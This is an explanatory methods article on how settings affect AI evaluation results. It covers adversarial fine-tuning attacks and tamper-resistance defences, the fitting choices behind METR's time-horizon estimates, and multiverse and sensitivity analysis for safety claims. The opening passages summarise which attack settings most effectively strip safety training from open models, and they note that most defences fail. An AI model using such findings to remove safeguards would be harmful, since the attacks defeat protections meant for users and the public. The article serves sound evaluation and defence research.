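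TamperBench suggests that the choice of optimiser is a low priority. Hossain and colleagues varied the learning rate, number of steps, schedule, chat template and LoRA rank, but kept the batch size at 16 and the optimiser at AdamW. In a separate check on Llama 3.1 8B, they added two other optimisers to the search. The most damaging settings still used AdamW, and the results were about the same. Increasing the harmful dataset from 64 to 3,000 examples mattered more, raising the top harmfulness score from about 0.63 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results cover one model and one kind of attack, so the priorities might differ for an experiment on emergent misalignment.

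Batch size can matter when models are close together. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measured 11 models every 100 steps during 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. At each point they multiplied safety, the error rate on the biosecurity questions in WMDP, by capability, the average accuracy on three general tests:

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

They then combined these scores over the whole run. When they halved the batch size from 8 to 4 for unprotected Llama 3.1 8B, its result fell from 0.314 to 0.292. This shift of 0.022 is larger than 7 of the 10 gaps between neighbouring models in their ranking, though they call the result stable because the 11 models range from 0.145 to 0.358. The new result is also just below the 0.297 that a protected Llama model scored at a batch size of 8. Whether that defence seems to help could therefore depend on the batch size, but checking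 this would require running the protected model at a batch size of 4 too.

The same ranking shows why a safety score needs a separate check of general ability. TAR had an average safety of 0.917. A model that guessed at random among four answers would score 0.75, so TAR chose the correct answer less often than chance, probably because it often failed to give a valid answer at all. Hossain and colleagues found this failure in 22 percent of another TAR model's answers to general questions. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original accuracy on a general test. Without that limit, the search selected a version of Qwen3-8B whose accuracy had fallen from 59 to 18 percent. The judge rated this version as very harmful, but it could have offered an attacker little real help.

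Comparing attacks with defences also requires similar effort in tuning both. Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences, mostly with settings from the original papers, but searched for the strongest attack on each. Most of the defences failed. The researchers then tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR. Tuning reduced Booster's harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against an attack deliberately weakened to use little data and few training steps, but every version still scored at least 0.82 against the full attack.

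Inherited settings can also damage a model before anyone attacks it. Another defence, CTRL, reduced Llama's accuracy on the general test from about 40 to 8 percent, even after Hossain and colleagues had cut its training from 50 epochs to 5. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data mixture caused a similar drop, so the cause was probably the data or the training settings rather than the idea behind the defence.

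Some checks need no additional training. The experimenter can compare the lengths and formats of the datasets before the first run, and test the finished model with and without its chat template. Testing saved checkpoints shows how the result develops over a run. However, if the learning rate is scheduled to fall during training, a checkpoint halfway through a long run is not the same as the end of a run half as long.

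Tests on smaller models can help experimenters decide which settings justify a compute-intensive run. In preliminary tests by Hossain and colleagues, one attack produced harmfulness scores of 0.81 on Qwen3-8B and 0.86 on the 32-billion-parameter version, and 0.83 and 0.93 on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The small-model results supported the same general conclusion but understated the scores. Very small models can also seem safer because their harmful answers are less detailed, even when they refuse no more often. After using a small model to find the settings that matter, experimenters should still repeat the two or three most important comparisons on the model the claim is about.

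## Checking the statistical model behind a headline number

After labeling the responses, an experimenter may still need a statistical model to turn thousands of successes and failures into one headline number. That model has settings too, such as the shape of a curve or a penalty on its parameters. These settings are easy to overlook, but an experimenter can check them quickly because refitting the model takes seconds and needs no new responses.

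The best-documented case comes from METR, a research nonprofit that introduced the time horizon. METR's headline figure is the 50 percent horizon, the task length, measured by how long the task takes humans, at which its fitted curve gives a model an even chance of success. AISI reports the horizon for cyber tasks at 80 percent success. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit METR's chart of these 50 percent horizons with helping to build support for slowing AI development, so the details of the fit matter outside statistics.

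### From task results to hours

Version 1.1 of METR's test, which it released in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a human about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

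P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task. The curve has two parameters, which METR estimates separately for each AI model. The first, h, is the 50 percent horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80 percent horizon:

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

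For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 50 percent horizon is about 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. The first is 10.3 times the second, so the slope β is ln 4 / ln 10.3, or about 0.6. The curve is shallow compared with one whose slope is 1.

| Human time for the task | Success with a 12-hour horizon and slope 0.6 | Same horizon, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.9% |
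| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 3 hours | 70% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 29% |

Both horizons come from the same two parameters, so the 80 percent figure is not an independent measurement. In a note on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can have a lower 80 percent horizon as a result. The extra successes flatten the whole curve, including the part that describes easier tasks.

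A model with an even chance of success at a given task length may still always complete some tasks of that length and always fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

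### The penalty on the slope

A logistic fit normally looks for the parameters that make the observed results most probable. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit maximised something slightly different:

C · Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)] − β²

S is the model's success rate on a task, p is the rate the curve predicts, and w gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. The sum measures how well the curve matches the results. The last term is a penalty, called regularization, that grows with the slope. With C set to 10, the penalty made the fitted curve flatter and its match to the results slightly worse.

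A flatter curve can lengthen or shorten the 50 percent horizon. As the slope changes, the curve pivots around the tasks that most constrain the fit, which are those the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. For a strong model, most of these are shorter than its horizon, because the test has few long tasks. If the pivot is at 3 hours, where a model succeeds 70 percent of the time (the numbers are invented), a flatter curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon rises.

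| Fit | Slope | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a penalty | 0.55 | 1 hour 8 minutes | 14 hours |
| Without a penalty | 0.61 | 1 hour 14 minutes | 12 hours |

For a weak model, most of the informative tasks are longer than its horizon, so when the penalty flattens the curve, the curve crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length and the estimated horizon falls. For a model of intermediate strength, the curve pivots close to the 50 percent point, so the horizon hardly changes.

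This matches what happened when METR removed the penalty. The 50 percent horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of earlier models changed less. The 80 percent horizons generally rose, especially for earlier models. Because the penalty had raised the estimates for the strongest models and lowered those for the weakest, it had made progress look slightly faster. But a 20 percent drop is only about a third of a doubling, and the trend from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6 covers roughly 14 doublings.

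METR calls the penalty a mistake but doesn't explain where it came from in its analysis or changelog. It may have been an inherited default, or someone may have chosen it without foreseeing its effect on strong models. The penalty is still in METR's code, but METR raised C from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter. Someone who checked only whether the code penalises the slope would therefore misunderstand both the old and new results.

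Other organisations can repeat such a mistake without fitting a model themselves. The research group Epoch AI, for example, takes its figures directly from METR's analysis, according to its *METR Time Horizons*.

### METR's own alternatives

After one mistake was found, Alexander Barry of METR checked how much other modelling choices mattered. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry refitted the data in many ways, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon.

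| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A different curve | up to 35% lower for recent models | up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | usually within 5 to 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | lower for most recent models |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower for recent models | little change |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | about 30% lower for the strongest models (plausibly 0 to 60%) | about 20% higher (plausibly 0 to 50%) |
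| A different sample of tasks | often a factor of 2 either way | not given separately |

The shape of the curve matters because a logistic curve predicts nearly certain success on very short tasks, and real models occasionally fail them. The fit penalizes each outcome by the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. A failure with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the total penalty, while a failure at the 50 percent point adds ln 2, or 0.7. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore flatten the entire curve.

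METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. Other models' 50 percent horizons did not fall substantially in the same test, probably because more of the tasks are beyond their horizons, which constrains the fitted curve.

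The alternatives included curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and methods that assume no particular shape. METR then tested how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the AI models predicted best. Under that curve, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of a little over 8 hours instead of 12. METR's published estimates, including the headline figure, still use a separate slope for each model.

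The result for private tasks shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate. METR has published about 15 percent of its tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, so a model could have seen them in training. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the RE-Bench tasks are removed. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one RE-Bench problem that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so METR thinks the scores are genuine and the drop is large because there are so few long tasks.

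### Errors in the human times

METR fits its model as if the human time for each task were exact, though it is often a rough estimate. METR calculated that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length. Averaging four successful attempts reduces that factor to about 1.6. But when nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80 percent of those estimates fall within a factor of 4. Times for the longest tasks are the least certain, since METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

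The tasks with the longest estimated human completion times are probably shorter than their labels, because a task is more likely to be in that group if someone has overestimated it. A strong model then gets credit for completing tasks labeled as 20 hours that a human could finish in 10.

Capping every task at 8 hours is a crude test for this. It lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15 percent, and some remained above 8 hours, which suggests that gross overestimates of a few tasks did not create the long horizons. METR also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It added artificial noise to the task lengths, refitted the curve 200 times at each noise level, and described the average effect as

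horizon with extra noise / original horizon = exp(kλ)

where λ is the amount of added noise, with 1 meaning as much as the data already contain. Setting λ to −1 estimates the horizon with no noise at all. For Opus 4.6, the correction was a reduction of 36 percent, which implies that doubling the noise would raise the horizon by about 56 percent on average. In individual simulations, though, the same amount of noise did anything from nothing to raising it by 150 percent. Nobody can observe the noise-free case, so the corrected figure is an extrapolation and METR warns against relying on it.

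The corrections also overlap. The table below gives Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon in hours. The uncorrected values are approximate because they are calculated from the corrected values and percentage changes that METR published.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise corrected | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
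| Logistic, with occasional failures on easy tasks | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull, a curve from survival analysis | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

After METR corrects for noise, the choice of curve changes the result by little more than an hour. A shared slope and a noise correction largely fix the same distortion, so adding up the separate effects would exaggerate the total.

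### How far the confidence interval covers these choices

METR concludes that reasonable alternative analyses mostly lower recent 50 percent horizons but generally keep them within the confidence intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a wide interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, and says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

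The estimates for Opus 4.5 also support METR's view about tasks. In January 2026, METR gave the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data for the larger version 1.1, gives about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The estimate barely changed, but the upper limit fell from 11 times the lower limit to about 4 times. Between the two estimates, METR also removed the penalty, but that probably accounts for little of the narrowing. The subject of the tasks can matter even more. When METR applied the method to tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

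An alternative can still matter even if it falls inside the interval. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts, so it accounts for chance in which tasks were in the test, but not for the shape of the curve or errors in the human times. Most of the alternatives also lower the estimate, and if they are right, the whole interval should move down. Combining private tasks with noise correction already puts Opus 4.6 at about the lower limit of 5.3 hours.

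How much these choices affect a conclusion depends on how precise the conclusion is. "Opus 4.6 can do many tasks that take a human several hours" holds in every cell of the table. "Opus 4.6 has a horizon longer than an 8-hour working day" holds for all four curves with the full set of tasks, but fails for all four after either the noise correction or the removal of public tasks. A safety policy with an 8-hour threshold would need better evidence than this test can supply.

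### Outside criticism

shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, objected that the curve could contradict the results it was meant to summarise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks lasting 1 to 2 hours. It had failed every task of 2 to 4 hours, and those failures pulled down the curve at shorter lengths too. In a discussion of the same post, one reply was that many other curves fit the data reasonably well and still produce an exponential trend.

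Both points are sound. The objection weakens any statement about one model's horizon, while the reply defends the trend across models. In a note for METR, Kwa concedes much of the objection and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks. Kwa explains that METR kept the logistic curve because it is easy to understand, the test is too small to support many more parameters, and the full analysis needs about 300,000 fits. Kwa also says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

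Nguyen and Fithian tried such a flexible curve. METR had fitted a separate one to each AI model, which did not improve predictions. Nguyen and Fithian instead assumed that human time relates to difficulty in the same way for every AI model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI model's ability, and f is a curve whose shape is estimated from the data, with the sole constraint that longer tasks can't be easier on average. A second version also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Both versions predicted held-out results better than METR's shared-slope curve on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used.

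The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 2-minute one. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The estimates changed substantially for six older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fell outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. For the strongest models, the different fits nearly coincided. The criticism applies mainly to how people read past progress, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that another flat or steep stretch could appear among longer tasks.

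In other reanalyses, the trend was also more robust than the individual figures. Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, used a method that assumes only that success never rises with task length, and got a horizon of just under 4 hours for Opus 4.5. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, and the confidence intervals for individual models widened by 14 percent.

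ErnestScribbler also found that counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, whereas most of METR's alternatives lowered them. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, its true length is probably more than six hours, so ignoring the attempt makes the task look shorter. METR leaves failed attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Both arguments have some force, and METR's records of why each person stopped would help settle how many failures to count.

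A much larger change comes from redefining the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares each AI model's success rate with that of humans on tasks of the same length, instead of with a fixed 50 percent. The resulting horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. Humans, like AI models, fail more often on long tasks, so a model can overtake them there with a success rate well below 50 percent. Because the two horizons measure different things, the faster doubling doesn't show that METR's fit is wrong.

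### The latest estimates

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the version 1.1 tasks. The strongest models had become too capable for those tasks. Fitting a different curve can't solve this problem, because any fit needs tasks long enough for the model to fail.

METR responded with longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, includes its own robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include more open-ended work and some tasks that METR estimates would take humans far longer than any in the earlier set. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish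 a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

Every task in version 1.1 takes less than a 40-hour week, so the new figure depends on the added tasks. Measuring how long people take on such tasks is expensive, and if METR has to estimate more of these times, errors in task length will matter more than they did for Opus 4.6.

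### Checking a fitted curve

The first check is to plot the observed success rates over the curve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this would have shown the 60 percent success rate just above its supposed horizon and the run of failures that caused the mismatch. The plot also shows whether results fall on both sides of the headline number. If nearly all fall on one side, the number is close to an extrapolation.

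An experimenter can also test the fitting code on simulated results. The test generates successes and failures from a known curve, with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, and fits a new curve to them. Over many repetitions, the fits should return those values on average. An unnoticed penalty would make the fitted slope consistently too low. Repeating the test with a weak model's horizon is useful because a penalty can shift the estimated horizons of weak and strong models in opposite directions.

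METR's experiment with the short tasks suggests another test, which is to change some of the real failures to successes and check that the headline number rises. If it falls, the number partly reflects the shape of the curve, and the experimenter should try a fit that gives less weight to surprising failures. To choose between fits, the experimenter should compare how well they predict results for whole families of tasks left out of the fitting. Leaving out single tasks is too easy a test, because results on the remaining tasks in a family can indicate the missing result.

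## Running a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis repeats all or part of an experiment with other defensible settings and records whether the conclusion changes. Checking the temperature, the judge and the cutoff separately doesn't show what happens when two of them change together.

An invented experiment can show each step. A company gives model A safety training and calls the result model B. Both models answer the same 200 harmful requests at a temperature of 0. A judge scores each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and a score of 3 or more counts as harmful. Model A gives 40 harmful responses and model B gives 20, so the company concludes that the training worked.

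### What ran, and what would overturn the claim

The first step is to log the final request to recover the settings the experiment actually used, including those that libraries filled in. The next is to rerun the original configuration and check whether the result reproduces. If it doesn't, there is no stable baseline for comparing other settings.

Two runs can share every named setting and still produce different scores. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one Qwen model through three evaluation packages with the same nominal settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and by up to 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. On TruthfulQA, one package compared the probabilities of whole answers, while another compared the probabilities of the answers' letter labels. Li and colleagues also reran their main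 experiment after a code audit found eight problems, including one that cut prompts short. The experimenter should fix errors like that before going further.

The next step is to state the claim in a form that a result could contradict. "Model B is safer" is too vague. The company could instead claim that training lowers the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response. It could decide that a clear increase under any defensible combination of settings would overturn this claim, while a smaller decrease would only change the estimated size of the effect. Deciding this early removes the temptation to narrow the claim later to fit the results.

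### Listing defensible alternatives

Psychologists have developed methods for this step. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, reanalysed two studies of fertility and religiosity. The original team had reported that at fertile times of the month, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious. To reach this result, the team had to decide which days counted as fertile, who counted as single and whom to exclude.

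Steegen et al. listed other values for each decision. They took them from the original team's publications where they could, which made the values hard to dismiss as unreasonable. Then they ran every combination that made sense. The first study's original result had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of 120 combinations gave a significant result (p below 0.05). The second study's original p-value was 0.004, and 88 of 210 combinations were significant.

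*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) recommends including an alternative specification only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. In a safety experiment, a temperature of 0.7 qualifies if the product uses it, but adding 0.71 would be redundant. A keyword judge that misses many refusals fails the validity condition if a better judge is available.

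Good places to look for alternatives are the product's documentation, the defaults of widely used libraries, and earlier papers on the same question. One person's list may still be too narrow. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five researchers independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 published studies, and only 34 percent of the reanalyses matched the original result within a set tolerance. Asking a colleague to write a separate list is an easy precaution.

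The experimenter should finish the list before seeing any results from the alternatives. Li and colleagues fixed their values, combinations and measure in advance, and they disclose that they chose afterwards which comparisons to highlight. Registering a single analysis in advance does not replace a sensitivity analysis. As Steegen et al. point out, an arbitrary choice is still arbitrary if a researcher makes it early, and readers still can't see what the other choices would have shown.

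The company lists temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0, cutoffs of 3, 4 and 5, and two judge prompts that agree equally well with human labels. Together these make 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations.

### Starting with the cheap settings

The cost of changing a setting depends on how much of the experiment has to run again.

| Setting to change | What the experimenter can reuse | New work for the company |
|---|---|---|
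| Cutoff, exclusion rule, fitted curve | saved scores | recalculation only |
| Judge or judge prompt | saved responses | 400 judge calls for each temperature |
| Temperature, system prompt, token limit | the models | 400 responses, then judging |
| Training settings | the training data | a new model, then responses and judging |

Running each of the 18 combinations from scratch would take 7,200 responses. If the company saves and reuses its responses and scores, it needs only 1,200 responses and 2,400 judge calls. It should first vary the settings that take the least compute to test, because a claim that reverses at another cutoff needs rewording before anyone starts more training runs. It should still test the temperature even if the result is stable at every cutoff, since the settings that are easiest to test may not be the ones that matter most.

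### Why one setting at a time is not enough

The simplest design changes one setting in the original configuration, then restores it before changing the next. A full factorial design runs every combination of settings. Here are the company's results for all 18 combinations, as the number of harmful responses out of 200 from model A and then from model B.

| Temperature | Judge prompt | Cutoff 3 | Cutoff 4 | Cutoff 5 |
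|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first | 40 / 20 | 18 / 10 | 6 / 3 |
| 0.7 | first | 42 / 22 | 20 / 15 | 7 / 9 |
| 1.0 | first | 44 / 24 | 21 / 20 | 8 / 18 |
| 0 | second | 56 / 28 | 28 / 15 | 9 / 5 |
| 0.7 | second | 58 / 31 | 30 / 21 | 10 / 12 |
| 1.0 | second | 60 / 34 | 31 / 32 | 12 / 25 |

Model B gives fewer harmful responses than model A at the original settings and in all five configurations that change one setting. At the original settings, B's rate is 10 percentage points lower than A's. Raising only the temperature to 1.0 leaves the gap at 10 points, and raising only the cutoff to 5 shrinks it to 1.5. Changing both makes B's rate 5 points higher than A's, at 9 percent against 4, although adding the two separate effects would predict a rate 1.5 points lower.

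Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one setting depends on the value of another. If D is A's rate minus B's, its size is

interaction = D(both changed) − D(temperature only) − D(cutoff only) + D(neither)

or −5 − 10 − 1.5 + 10 = −6.5 points. A higher temperature hardly changes how many harmful responses B gives, but it makes more of them severe, and only the high cutoff can show this. The company already has the scores it needs to find this reversal. Completing the whole table takes 800 more judge calls than changing one setting at a time.

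Settings also interact in real experiments. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers to resist small changes designed to fool them. When they raised the batch size from 128 to 512 in one model, its accuracy under attack fell from 56.6 to 50.2 percent. When they also raised the learning rate in proportion, accuracy was 55.5 percent. Most of the loss came from a mismatch between the two settings, but changing the batch size alone would have suggested that large batches do serious damage.

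The effect of a setting can depend on the model and the set of tasks being tested. According to *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, a small change to a simulated game shifted one leading model's cooperation rate by 76 points and another's by 1. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a change of language roughly doubled one agent's breakdown rate on retail tasks but reduced it on airline tasks. A check on one model or set of tasks may therefore not apply to another.

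A full factorial design with ten settings and three values each has 59,049 combinations. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random sample when there are too many. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies*, Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues recommend methods that separate the variation in results due to single settings from the variation due to combinations. When each run is expensive, a smaller option is to test combinations of only the two or three settings most likely to interact.

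### Separating the spread from sampling error

Results also vary because an experiment uses a limited number of requests. For a rate p among n independent requests, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

If researchers repeated the experiment many times with new requests of the same kind, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true rate. In *Position*'s example of 75 successes in 150 trials, the interval runs from about 42 to 58 percent. *Position* also lists evaluations that used only 40 or 50 requests. With 50 requests and an observed rate of 50 percent, the interval runs from about 36 to 64 percent. The formula works poorly for rates near 0 or 100 percent, where the exact Clopper–Pearson interval that *Position* uses is safer.

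A model often gives similar responses to the same request, so ten responses to each of 200 requests contain less information than one response to each of 2,000 different requests. The experimenter can account for this with a bootstrap, which involves drawing 200 requests at random with replacement, keeping all ten responses to each, recalculating the rate, and repeating this thousands of times. The range of the middle 95 percent of these rates is a 95 percent confidence interval.

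In the company's original configuration, the intervals are about 15 to 26 percent for model A and 6 to 15 percent for model B. Although these intervals touch, the difference may still be unlikely to be chance. That depends on how many requests changed outcome in each direction, as in the earlier comparison of attack configurations. Suppose 12 requests drew harmful responses from both models, 28 only from A and 8 only from B. If the training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 800 experiments. The interval for the difference is about 4 to 16 percentage points.

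The same test helps to interpret the reversals. With the first prompt, a temperature of 0.7 and a cutoff of 5, model B gives 9 severe responses to A's 7, which could easily be chance. At a temperature of 1.0, B gives 18 to A's 8. If 4 requests drew severe responses from both models, then 14 drew one only from B and 4 only from A (p = 0.03). The second prompt also shows an increase, from 12 to 25, but it was applied to the same responses, so it isn't independent confirmation. The company also looked at 18 combinations of settings, which made it more likely to find a small p-value somewhere. It should repeat this comparison with new requests before treating the result as established.

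More requests would narrow the intervals but not the spread between settings. With 2,000 requests, the interval around a rate of 10 percent would run from about 9 to 11 percent, but model B's rate would still range from roughly 1.5 to 17 percent across the 18 combinations.

Chance also inflates the highest rate in any set of results. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares 672 pairs of setups that differ only in whether they take the maximum or the mean over several prompts. The maximum is higher than the mean even for a model that guesses. Researchers looking for the worst case can still report the maximum, as long as they test every model on the same number of combinations.

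### A verdict for each degree of effect

The rates are not robust to changes in the settings. Model A's rate ranges from 3 to 30 percent and model B's from 1.5 to 17. Much of this variation comes from the cutoff, but even with the cutoff held at 3, A's rate ranges from 20 to 30 percent and B's from 10 to 17. The company should report these ranges with the settings that produced them.

The ranking holds in 13 of the 18 combinations and reverses in 5. Li and colleagues summarise such counts as

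minority share = min(N₊, N₋) / N

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of combinations that favour each model and N is the total. Here it is 5/18, or 28 percent. A share of zero means that no combination reverses the ranking, and 50 percent means an even split. The measure treats a lead of one response and a lead of thirteen alike, so it needs the sizes of the differences beside it. All five reversals occur at temperatures above 0 with a cutoff of 4 or 5.

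The results support only part of the company's claim. With a cutoff of 3, training lowered the number of harmful responses by 43 to 50 percent at every temperature and with both prompts. With a cutoff of 5 and a temperature of 1.0, training roughly doubled the number of severe responses. An accurate statement would include both findings, with the caveat that the second needs replication. If the company's chatbot runs at 1.0, the increase in severe responses may matter more than everything else in the table.

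B looked better in 13 of the 18 combinations, but that share depends on which values the company chose to list, so it is not a 72 percent probability that the training worked. If the company had also included a cutoff of 2, and B had looked better in all six new combinations, the count would have risen to 19 of 24 without any new evidence about severe harm.

A single summary number has a similar weakness. The sociologists Cristobal Young and Katherine Holsteen proposed a robustness ratio, which *Stress contagion in school* uses to summarise 9,240 statistical models:

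robustness ratio = mean effect / √(σ_S² + σ_M²)

Here σ_S is the average standard error from sampling, and σ_M is the standard deviation of the effect across models. Their rule of thumb treats a ratio above 2 as robust. In the company's table, the mean difference is 4.3 points and its standard deviation across combinations is 6.1. With an average standard error of about 2.7 points, the ratio is roughly 0.65. This correctly indicates that the overall result is fragile, but it does not show the steady improvement at a cutoff of 3 or the possible harm at 5.

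### From a table to a specification curve

A multiverse analysis is a factorial design applied to defensible choices, leaving out combinations that make no sense. Steegen et al. display the p-values in a grid so that readers can see which choices affect the result. In the second fertility study, the results depended heavily on whether women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single. Steegen et al. conclude that the next study should use a clearer question. A safety team whose result depends on the judge prompt could likewise write a more precise definition of harm.

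A specification curve shows the estimated effect from each analysis, sorted from lowest to highest, with marks underneath that identify the choices behind each one. Simonsohn and colleagues applied it to a paper reporting that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable analyses, with estimates ranging from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were in the predicted direction, but only 37 (about 2 percent) were also statistically significant, which is no more than chance might produce.

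The method also includes a joint test of all the analyses. Simonsohn and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the hurricanes' names, which removed any real link between names and deaths, and recalculated the whole curve each time to see what chance alone would produce. The published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), tests three findings this way and rates one robust, one weak and one not robust at all.

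The company could adapt the test by randomly choosing, for each request, whether to swap the two models' results. It would need to keep all 18 scores for a request together, because the 18 combinations reuse the same responses and are far from independent. If training made no difference, the swaps shouldn't matter, so the company would recalculate the median difference after each round and check how often it was at least as large as the real median, 3.25 points. It would still need to read the table, because a significant median would give no information about the severe responses.

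### Multiverse studies of language models

Li and colleagues provide one of the examples closest to a safety experiment. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks, varying the prompt, temperature, number of worked examples and scoring method. Some of these settings are defaults in common software, while others, such as a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, are less common on these benchmarks. The table shows the largest minority share among the three pairs of models, with and without the less common settings.

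| Benchmark | Combinations | Largest minority share | Without less common settings | Orders of the three models found, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (falsehoods) | 48 | 47.9% | 40.7% | 5 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 48 | 43.8% | 40.7% | 4 |
| ToxiGen (implicit hate) | 48 | 35.4% | 44.4% | 5 |
| XSTest (excessive refusal) | 48 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs (social bias) | 12 | 25.0% | 0% | 3 |

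On XSTest, an evaluator could obtain any ranking of the three models by choosing among these settings. When the models answered in free text, interactions between settings accounted for 41 to 54 percent of the variation in scores, so changing one setting at a time would have missed much of it. The minority share doesn't account for sampling error. With about 295 questions per benchmark, a few answers can change which of two similar models ranks higher, and this probably explains some of the reversals.

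Larger gaps between models are more stable. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations. The questions mostly test general ability, though some come from TruthfulQA. The score of one model, gemma4-31b, ranged from 31 to 89 percent. Four models came first in at least one configuration, but two of them won 24 of the 26, with median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 questions. The other two won one configuration each, by one and three questions. Counting the possible winners exaggerates the instability unless the margins are reported too.

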